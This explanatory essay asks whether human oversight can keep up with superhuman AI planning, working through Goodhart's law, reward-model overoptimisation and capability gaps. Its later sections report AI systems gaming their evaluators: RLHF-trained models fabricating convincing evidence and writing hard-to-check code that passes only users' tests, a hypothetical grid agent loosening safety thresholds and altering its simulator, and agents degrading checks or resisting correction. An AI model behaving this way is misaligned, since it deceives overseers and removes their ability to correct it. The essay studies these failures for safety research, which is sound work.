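# Can human oversight keep pace with superhuman AI planning? The Goodhart and capability-gap arguments

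## What it would mean for oversight to keep pace

Human oversight of AI means that people judge what an AI system does or proposes, and can correct or stop it. Developers rely on it when they train AI systems, and companies rely on it when they deploy them. Regulators rely on it too. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, found appeals to human oversight or control in the European Union's AI Act, American risk guidance and the OECD's principles for AI. All of this assumes that overseers can tell good work from bad. Researchers disagree about how long that will stay true as AI systems become better than people at the work, especially at planning.

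Suppose the board of a company that supplies groceries from forty warehouses gives an AI system harder and harder jobs. The first is to rewrite the program that sets how much milk each warehouse orders. None of the directors can program, but the company's engineers can read the changes, run the new version on last year's sales and go back to the old one if shelves start to empty. A mistake shows up within days and spoils some milk.

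Next the board asks the AI to run a project to install a new ordering system at all forty sites within nine months. The AI chooses suppliers, sets schedules and sends thousands of messages. The directors see a monthly report of money spent, sites finished and complaints received. They can send an auditor to three of the sites, and they can halt the project. They cannot read everything, so they depend on summary figures, most of which the AI compiled. A supplier contract that costs little to sign but would be ruinously expensive to leave might go unnoticed for months.

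Then the AI proposes a ten-year strategy in which the company closes fifteen warehouses, takes long leases near two ports and borrows to buy a haulage firm. The directors can check the arithmetic, have lawyers read the leases and pay for a rival forecast, but they cannot test the strategy on last year's sales. They will find out whether it works only over the next ten years, and switching off the AI will not bring back warehouses the company has already sold. They have to decide based on an argument from a system that may have more expertise in logistics than any of them.

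Employers hand work to people in much the same order. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on how far it has automated its own AI research, describes new staff who fix a broken export button, more experienced staff who find out why a network slows down under load, and senior staff who decide what the team should build next quarter. People who do well at one level get to try the next. For an AI system, a good record is weaker evidence of readiness for the next level, because the tests that established its record on code do not exist for strategy.

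Oversight can keep pace with an AI system without the overseer matching its skill, just as a board can supervise work its members couldn't do themselves. But as the system improves, the overseer's verdicts must stay accurate enough, and arrive early enough, for a correction to prevent serious harm. Accuracy and timing can fail separately. For example, the directors might understand a supplier contract perfectly, but only a month after the AI signed it.

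### Oversight, control and alignment

Writers on AI often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it when it misbehaves, which makes oversight a part of control. Manheim and Homewood distinguish the two, drawing on research on company boards that defines control as the capacity to start, limit or end an action, and oversight as watching what others do without doing it oneself. When they apply this to AI, control happens before or during a system's operation and prevents failures. Oversight mostly happens afterwards or at the level of policy, and it detects failures, repairs the damage and gives people a reason to avoid the next one. The two overlap when a person watches a system live and steps in.

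In the grocery company, a bank rule that rejects any payment above £50,000 without a director's signature is control, while the monthly review of what the AI bought is oversight. If the directors lower the limit because of the review, they are acting on their judgement through a control. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight meant to prevent harm always needs some control to work through.

Control can also work without live judgement. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise. Engineers set its limits in advance, which works because they know the pump and the situations it will meet. Nobody can list all the situations a ten-year strategy will meet. The board could cap the borrowing, but it would still have to judge whether the plan is any good.

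Alignment is separate from oversight and concerns whether the system has the right aims. Leike, Krueger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind described the problem in 2018 as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. A capable AI that wanted what the directors want would propose a sensible strategy even if nobody read it, while an AI with bad aims might still do little harm if the board caught every bad proposal. Oversight therefore matters most when nobody can be sure about alignment, as is the case now. In practice, alignment also depends on oversight, because developers use overseers' judgements to give a system its aims.

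### Judgement as a training signal

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers, and then on preferences, which *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes may come from people or from other AI models. Typically, a rater sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Training uses far more answers than people could rate, so developers often build a reward model, a second model trained on a sample of human ratings to predict the rest. It scores each answer, and a wider gap between two scores means a more confident prediction of which answer a person would prefer. The developers then adjust the main model so that its answers score higher. Leike and colleagues proposed combining a learned reward with an optimiser in this way as a general route to alignment, partly because users often understand what they want only implicitly and cannot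 write it as a formula. For code, developers can also reward a model for passing tests.

All of these scores are proxies, which are measurable stand-ins, such as ratings or test results, that training optimises in place of the true goal. Suppose a developer trained the grocery company's AI on directors' ratings of strategy papers. Training would then optimise for whether the directors liked a paper when they read it, although the true goal is for the company to be in good health ten years from now.

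The overseer's judgement is therefore both a check on the system and what the system is trained to satisfy, which makes every weakness in that judgement more serious. If the directors favour confident forecasts, a bad paper may occasionally get past them in a meeting. If the training ratings reflect the same bias, the system learns to write confident forecasts, which it then submits to the same directors. This is why researchers treat oversight as a problem of training as well as supervision. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for instance, describes the task as supplying an accurate reward signal even when the work is too complex for people to verify directly.

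### Three parts of the capability gap

The capability gap is how much more able the overseen system is than its overseer at a given task. Researchers have begun to quantify it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues on how the chance of successful oversight changes with the size of the gap. But a single number doesn't show whether the system exceeds its overseer in speed and volume, comprehension, or planning horizon, and these gaps have different remedies.

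Speed and volume are the simplest parts of the gap. Suppose the grocery AI makes ten thousand purchasing decisions a day and a clerk needs one minute to judge each of them. The company would need about twenty-one clerks on eight-hour shifts, which is expensive but possible. Real cases already go well beyond this. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 its model Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software error, and that the engineer in charge estimated a person would have needed four years for the job. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is beyond what an expert could understand.

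The comprehension gap is the part of a system's reasoning or plan that the overseer cannot follow, and adding reviewers does little to close it. Manheim and Homewood observe that further review can make up for human error, but not for reviewers who lack the understanding to recognise a given kind of failure. In their example, an AI changes the code of a complex system. Watching the changes live achieves little, because even the system's developers often do not know what a change will affect.

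An overseer can still check a result without following the method if the task has a clear test of success. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. An overseer who could never have found the changes behind these speedups can still time the program, but their verdict is only as reliable as the correctness checks.

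A system's planning horizon is how far ahead, in time or in steps, it considers consequences when choosing its actions. The directors may understand the whole strategy and still be unable to tell whether the port leases will pay off in year eight. They may also misread a single step. Buying a haulage firm could look like a waste of money for five years if its purpose only appears in the sixth. The directors lack evidence in these cases, and neither more clerks nor a clearer explanation will make it arrive sooner.

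A system can be far ahead of people on one of these and level or behind on another. The fuel injection controller is much faster than any driver, yet engineers understand it completely and it plans nothing. An adviser who submitted one page a month would give the board ample time to read it, but they might not be able to follow even the first page. People are better than AI at some kinds of work. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still falls well short when it has to choose the goals. The grocery company could therefore have an AI whose code its engineers have no time to read, but whose strategy its directors can rightly reject. Evidence of trouble with the code would not show whether the directors can judge the strategy.

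### Where the question came from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a good short definition of keeping pace in a 1959 talk, published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued that to avoid disaster, human understanding of machines should develop at the same rate as their performance. He rejected the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. He allowed that they might come to understand any machine "sooner or later", but warned that this might happen long after the machine had finished its task, when criticism no longer made any difference.

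Wiener's evidence was modest. After ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, programs that learned checkers could beat their programmers, though they were still clumsy in the endgame. But his account of what goes wrong has aged well. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who falls over because he can no longer sense the position of his body. An off switch is of little use to an operator who learns too late that he should have pressed it. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The example combines a bad proxy, since bottles are not profit, with feedback that comes too late. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in because the action is "so fast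 and irrevocable", they had better be sure beforehand that the machine has the purpose they really want.

The name "scalable oversight" came more than half a century later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made it one of five practical research problems and was mainly concerned with the time and effort that careful judging takes. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, training would reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the developer relies on quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can satisfy by covering the dirt up. The paper assumes that a sound way of judging exists but is too laborious to use often, so its suggestions aim to train systems with only a few careful judgements. In one of them,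 the robot sees its true reward in only a small share of training episodes and has to learn which quick signals predict it, and when those signals can be trusted.

By 2022 the emphasis had moved from cost, the concern in 2016, to the overseer's ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both difficulties. The distinction matters because money can buy more hours of inspection but can't as easily buy an inspector who understands the work. The grocery board faces mostly the cost problem when it oversees the nine-month project, and mostly the ability problem when it reads the ten-year strategy.

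### The dispute in late 2026

AI now writes 75% or more of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to company reports that Bodkin and colleagues collect. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's newest model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind people in some important areas. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best of the leading models averaged 65% on the office work of the research group Epoch AI, which includes planning research projects. Hong (2026) then tested stronger models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and they also missed the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

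There are two arguments that oversight will fall behind as AI planning systems improve. The Goodhart argument is that the harder training pushes a system towards an overseer's approval, the more the system will exploit flaws in the overseer's judgement. It is named after Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The capability-gap argument is that overseers cannot reliably judge plans that are too complex or too long for them to follow, so their approval becomes less informative as the plans get better. The main reply is that checking is often much easier than doing, and that AI tools, such as debates between AI systems in front of a human judge, can strengthen overseers along with the systems they oversee.

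## Goodhart's law: why an imperfect measure fails under strong optimisation

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote about Britain's difficulties in managing its money supply. Central banks hoped to control the economy using statistical relationships they had observed, such as the one between interest rates and the amount of money people held. Goodhart remarked that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The old pattern reflected how banks and their customers behaved before central banks used it to set policy, and that behaviour changed once they did.

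The popular wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities.

In AI training, the measure is a proxy such as a reward model's score, and selecting for high scores creates the optimisation pressure. A developer who trains a model on millions of scored answers applies far more of this pressure than a board that picks the better of two strategy papers.

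### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. Suppose the grocery board asks its AI for a thousand strategy papers and has a reward model score them. Each score reflects the paper's true quality plus some luck. The top-scoring paper is probably good, but luck almost certainly raised its score, so the score overstates its quality. This is unavoidable because every inexact measure has some noise, but it is the easiest variant to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends Bayes' rule, which lets an overseer who knows how noisy the scores are adjust the high ones downward.

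Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike any in which people had checked the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A reward model has the same weakness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. If the board's reward model was trained on papers with two or three forecasts each and learned that more forecasts make a better paper, it may give a very high score to a paper with four hundred.

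Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, well-run warehouses get few complaints, but an AI could reduce complaints by shutting the complaints line, without improving the warehouses.

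Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent that has its own goals and knows how the overseer measures performance. In the classic example, which may be a legend, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. An AI running the installation project might know which three sites the auditor will visit and do its best work there. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, its experiments probably did not capture this variant because the models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and the measured patterns might break down once models can do so.

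### The arithmetic of a noisy score

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus an error, M = G + X. For the strategy papers, M is the score, G is the paper's true quality and X is the reward model's error. Suppose G and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The board should expect a paper that scores m to have a quality of m/2, because quality and error follow the same distribution and so contribute equally to the score on average. A paper that scores 6 therefore has an expected quality of 3. Only about one paper in 90,000 scores above 6, and a perfect judge who selected the same fraction by quality alone would get papers with a quality of at least 4.2. The error lowers the quality of the papers selected, but a higher score still means a higher expected quality.

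This depends on the shape of the error's distribution. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as it does for stock market returns. If the error still has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but has the heavy-tailed density 2/(π(1 + x²)²), the expected quality of a paper with a given score is as follows.

| Score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
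|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

The two columns are similar up to a score of 3. Above that, the values in the heavy-tailed column fall back towards 0, the quality of an average paper, and are roughly 4/m for high scores.

This happens because different combinations of quality and error can produce a score of 6. With normal errors, a paper with a quality of 3 and an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as an average paper (quality 0) with an error of 6. With heavy-tailed errors, the average paper with an error of 6 is more than six times as likely as the paper with a quality of 3 and an error of 3. In that case, a board that sees a score of 20 can infer that the reward model's error is very large, but it can infer very little about the paper's quality.

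Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assumed that the goal and the error are independent and that the goal has a finite average. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected goal among everything that passes returns to its ordinary average as the passing score rises. If the error's tail instead thins out faster than any exponential, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal rises without limit.

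### Back to the average, or below it

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied whether a measure still correlates with the goal among the top-scoring candidates. They call Goodhart's law weak if that correlation falls to zero and strong if it turns negative. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error (the difference between measure and goal) follows an exponential distribution, the expected goal rises as selection gets stronger and then stays flat, so further selection neither helps nor hurts. When the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, the expected goal rises, drops sharply and ends where it would have been with no selection. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the measure becomes an excellent guide to the goal at the extremes.

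Their results also suggest that even a good measure may fail under mild optimisation. If the error follows a power law and the correlation between measure and goal is 0.99, selecting less than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

Majka and El-Mhamdi use the same words differently, because they classify cases by the goal's final value. Goodhart's law is benign if the correlation falls to zero but the goal still rises towards its maximum, as it does with normal errors in the table. It is weak if the goal stays some way below its maximum, and strong only if the goal falls to its minimum. The heavy-tailed case in the table is therefore strong by the 2024 definition but weak by the 2025 one.

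The difference matters for safety. A board that chose papers under the heavy-tailed error would waste its effort, but would end up with a paper of average quality. As long as the errors were independent of quality, selecting by a passing score could not push expected quality below the average, because a better paper needs less luck to reach any passing score and so has at least as good a chance of passing as a worse one.

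Strong optimisation can push the goal below its average only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail where the goal is worse. With enough optimisation pressure, the expected goal falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a milder case in which errors tend to be larger when the goal is low, and the goal falls to its minimum of zero, although its average is one.

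An imperfect measure can fail even without heavy tails. If the goal and the error are normally distributed, the expected goal at a score of m is m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, this is −m/4, so a higher score means worse work on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude such cases by assuming that the goal varies more than the error.

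This kind of dependence is easy to imagine in oversight. A dishonest writer can promise anything in a strategy paper, without being limited, as an honest writer is, to what the company can deliver. Overseers may therefore be most likely to enormously overestimate the worst papers.

### Goals left out of the measure

A measure can also fail because it omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so getting more of one attribute eventually means having less of another.

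Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention caps the sum of their squares at 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, because the other two are harder to measure. In the simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point, and the same happens for every other pair. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. An even split would have given 5 of each and a total of 20.

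The general theorem describes a worse outcome. Under two conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually makes the person worse off by any given amount. The first is, loosely, that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the typical reason, since another pound of revenue matters less and less as the omitted attributes decline. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do that much damage. The theorem therefore gives no reason for alarm about a system that can harm only a few things slightly. Leaving suppliers' goodwill out of the grocery company's objective would be more serious, because suppliers could refuse to deal with the company at all.

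Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave the omitted attributes exactly as they are. Improving the proxy then improves true utility, but in practice nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. The second is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals so that it always covers whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot does not destroy resources needlessly and changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. The second remedy is close to what Wiener asked for in 1960, and it depends on the robot not interfering with the revisions.

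### Gaming an evaluation and degrading it

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies an older finding from economics that employees shift effort from tasks their employer cannot easily measure to tasks it can. In the paper's model, good work has several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among all the dimensions. If it gives the evaluation any weight, it puts less effort into the uncovered dimensions than the ideal division would.

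They also prove that giving an agent more tools makes this worse. Each tool has to be checked, and so does each interaction between tools. If every pair interacts, ten tools give 55 things to check and a hundred give 5,050. A company that could afford five checks per tool would cover 91% of them with ten tools and 10% with a hundred. Coverage falls towards zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

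These results compare the agent with an ideal one, and an agent that falls short may still do useful work. Neglect is also less severe than the losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because effort on an uncovered dimension cannot fall below zero. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score covers only one dimension, but such a score would cause no distortion if it gave every dimension its proper weight. Counting dimensions can therefore mislead, and the practical question is whether the score responds to everything that matters.

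The argument so far concerns an agent that games a fixed evaluation, which Wang and Huang call the Goodhart regime. In their Campbell regime, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the agent also puts some of its effort into making the evaluation less accurate, for instance by producing work that is harder to assess. The overseer can respond to gaming with better checks, but in the Campbell regime a capable agent might degrade the checks faster than the overseer can improve them.

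Wang and Huang make two conjectures about the second regime. The first is that above some threshold of capability, an agent benefits from degrading the evaluation. Below it, the agent gains more from real work, but real work has diminishing returns. The second is that just above this threshold there may be a "capability trap", in which a more capable agent leaves its overseer worse off. They have only a partial proof of the first, and the second depends on it. Both also assume that evaluation covers less as agents grow more capable, which Wang and Huang call plausible but not undeniable.

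### From unavoidable error to a limit on optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, October 2025) combines several of these ideas into an argument, summarised below, that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation.

1. Training never produces a model that fully meets its objective. The model cannot represent perfect behaviour, it learns from a limited sample of situations, and training ends before it reaches the optimum.
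2. The objective is itself only a proxy. What people want is vague, depends on context and is sometimes inconsistent, so nobody can write it down as a formula. A reward model learned from ratings has its own errors.
3. Some gap between the developer's intention and the training objective is therefore unavoidable. Under strong optimisation, what happens depends on how heavy the gap's tail is compared with the goal's.
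4. Nobody can measure those tails without the formula that the second premise rules out, so nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.
5. A complex goal leaves many dimensions along which the gap can grow. A thin tail is therefore unlikely, and harm from continued optimisation is a "plausible default".
6. Capable agents will also tend to resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody interferes (the idea of instrumental convergence). The harm may therefore be irreversible.

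The first two premises are hard to dispute, but they show only that there is some error, not how large it is or what its tail looks like. One of the errors the first premise describes is even on the safe side, since a developer who stops training early accepts it deliberately, and early stopping is one of the remedies Maier and colleagues propose.

The argument's weak step is from the fourth premise to the fifth. A breaking point that nobody can locate might lie far beyond any optimisation pressure that developers will apply. The fifth premise relies on the many dimensions of human goals to rule this out, but many dimensions do not by themselves give the error a heavy tail. An error that is the sum of many small, independent mistakes tends towards a normal distribution, which has a light tail. Even if the error is heavy-tailed, strong optimisation returns the goal to its average only if the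 error is independent of the goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's better reason to expect heavy tails is feedback. A deployed system changes the world it acts on, and its mistakes can compound. In their simulation, a recommender adapts to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen, and the measure underestimates how strongly this happens. The measure and the true goal have a correlation of 0.8. Among 100,000 versions of the recommender, the best reached 56,539 on the true goal, while the version that scored highest on the measure reached only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present this toy case as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that choosing the top scorer on a measure can give a result far below the best available, even when the measure correlates well with the goal.

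In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more directly that strong optimisation can cause harm. They consider a very capable agent with a fixed objective that rewards outcomes, regardless of how the agent achieves them. For example, an agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent acting at random would not be capable enough to do either.

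Their theorem sets a minimum on how much information about human preferences the objective must contain for the agent to avoid catastrophe. The minimum rises when safe outcomes are harder to identify, and when the objective must identify more of them in case some are unattainable. If a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome only one time in a million, the objective must identify roughly a million safe outcomes.

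The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. If that were true, human feedback would be nearly useless, because people could never rate enough examples. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the minimum stays prohibitively high. Their argument depends on another strong assumption, that a whole group is no easier to reach than a single outcome in it.

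So it remains unproved that harm is the default. Maier and colleagues have a better case if they argue from precaution. If crossing the breaking point might be irreversible and nobody knows where it is, a limit can be worth its drawbacks even when the chance of crossing is modest. How strict the limit should be then depends on whether developers can notice trouble in time.

### Stopping in time

The fourth premise is that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, but a developer may not need to. They can check samples of the system's work during training with a slower, more careful measure that isn't used to train it, such as several hours of expert inspection. They then stop training when the careful measure stops rising while the training score continues to rise.

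This would be easy in the worked example. Among papers with similar scores, true quality has a standard deviation of about 1, so a hundred careful judgements are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.2 and notice a fall from 1.5 to 0.8. Marklund and colleagues also show that moderate optimisation can help. Under mild conditions, however little information about preferences the designer can supply, some combination of objective and optimisation pressure does better than the best policy chosen without that information. They call this Goldilocks' Law, but it does not identify the right level of pressure.

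Held-out checks also have limits. Each time a developer uses one to decide which version of a model to keep, they select for passing that check, and over many rounds it becomes a target too. The check must also produce a result before the harm is done, and for a ten-year strategy nobody has one that does so within the training period. The developer must also be able to reverse the effects of optimising slightly too far.

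Developers limit optimisation in a third way, by penalising the new model for drifting away from a trusted one. They usually measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is small when the new model gives each answer about as often as the trusted one does. Training then maximises the expected score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the new model to the kinds of answers that the reward model scores reliably.

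Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the trusted model produces an answer with a score above 1,000 once in a billion attempts, purely because of such errors. A new model that does so once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 1. Its KL divergence from the trusted model is only about 0.013 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Rarer and more extreme errors allow a larger gain in score for less divergence, so there are models with an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality has a light tail, these models are hardly better than the trusted one. This is the "catastrophic Goodhart" of the paper's title. The name is a little misleading, since the theorem describes a return to the trusted model's level of quality, which is harmful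 only if that level was already harmful.

If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, the same trick would take about 500 nats, and the penalty would rule it out. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality can rise without limit as developers relax the penalty. With heavy tails, they have shown that the bad models exist, but not that training finds them.

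To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two openly available reward models on tens of thousands of random strings and answers written by a language model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, though the result for random strings was ambiguous on the larger model. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, but it gives some evidence against heavy tails in these reward models.

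The penalty may still not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found that true quality fell as optimisation continued, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, because the features that earn an answer a mistakenly high score may also make it worse. In one of their examples, the errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality, but they are large for middling answers and absent for the others. Expected quality then stays in the middling range however high the score goes.

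Developers could also cap the reward, which limits the size of any single error in it. This works well when extreme scores are always mistakes. But a trading system with capped rewards gets the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one, and the grocery company's ten-year strategy could fail in the same way.

The penalty has another drawback, which is more serious for superhuman planning. If true quality has a light tail, limiting the KL divergence also limits how much the new model can improve on the trusted one. If quality is normally distributed, for example, an improvement of three standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least 4.5 nats. A developer who wants plans far better than the trusted model's has to loosen the penalty, and then depends more on the reward model's accuracy on plans unlike those it was trained on.

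## What experiments show about AI systems gaming their evaluators

Most experiments on gaming compare the score a system was optimised for with a more careful assessment of the same work that was not used in the optimisation. The difference between the two could grow because developers optimise harder, systems become stronger or tasks become longer. There is good evidence that harder optimisation increases the difference, and weaker evidence that longer tasks do. Stronger systems often show a smaller difference on the same task, which a simple reading of Goodhart's law would not predict.

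### Optimising against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured the effect of harder optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Buying enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced human raters with a "gold standard" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the results to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. Then they optimised a language model for a proxy's score and tracked how the gold standard model scored its answers.

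They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself, so that high-scoring answers become more common. With both methods the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score R:

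- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors undo the benefit. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The score would return to its starting level at d = 5, but only with about 200 billion answers. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

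Larger proxies had a smaller β, and the change was smooth enough to predict how high the gold score would peak. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. So a better evaluator did allow more optimisation before the gold score began to fall. The size of the language model mattered less, though only two sizes were compared. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical.

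Developers can also replace the proxy during training by collecting fresh ratings of the model's latest answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that doing this k times in equal stages would add βd log k to the final gold score in reinforcement learning. They assumed, but did not test, that α and β stay the same at every stage.

The main weakness of the experiment is that its gold standard was a model. It shows how far a small model's judgement departs from a larger model's under optimization pressure, and two models of the same family may share mistakes that don't appear in either score. It also leaves out errors in the human ratings used to train the gold model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, but it also used a model, GPT-4, as the judge.

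KL divergence is also a poor guide to how much gaming to expect when the optimization methods differ. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain in score. A small change can be enough to game an evaluator that has a weakness close to the system's existing behavior. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that raised a system's pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

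### Answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people judge the work of two small language models, with 7 billion parameters each, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. Other people, working without a time limit, had already determined the correct answers. In the second task, which was programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write tests and run it. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

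For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of that task and one on general preferences between chatbots' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this method after seeing that students tended to write only two or three simple tests themselves.

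| Training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. In the first case, the readers ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The evaluators' effort had not dropped. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

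The reading model had learned to make up more convincing evidence and to stop contradicting itself. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so students relied on their own tests, which it had become good at passing. In one example, its program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

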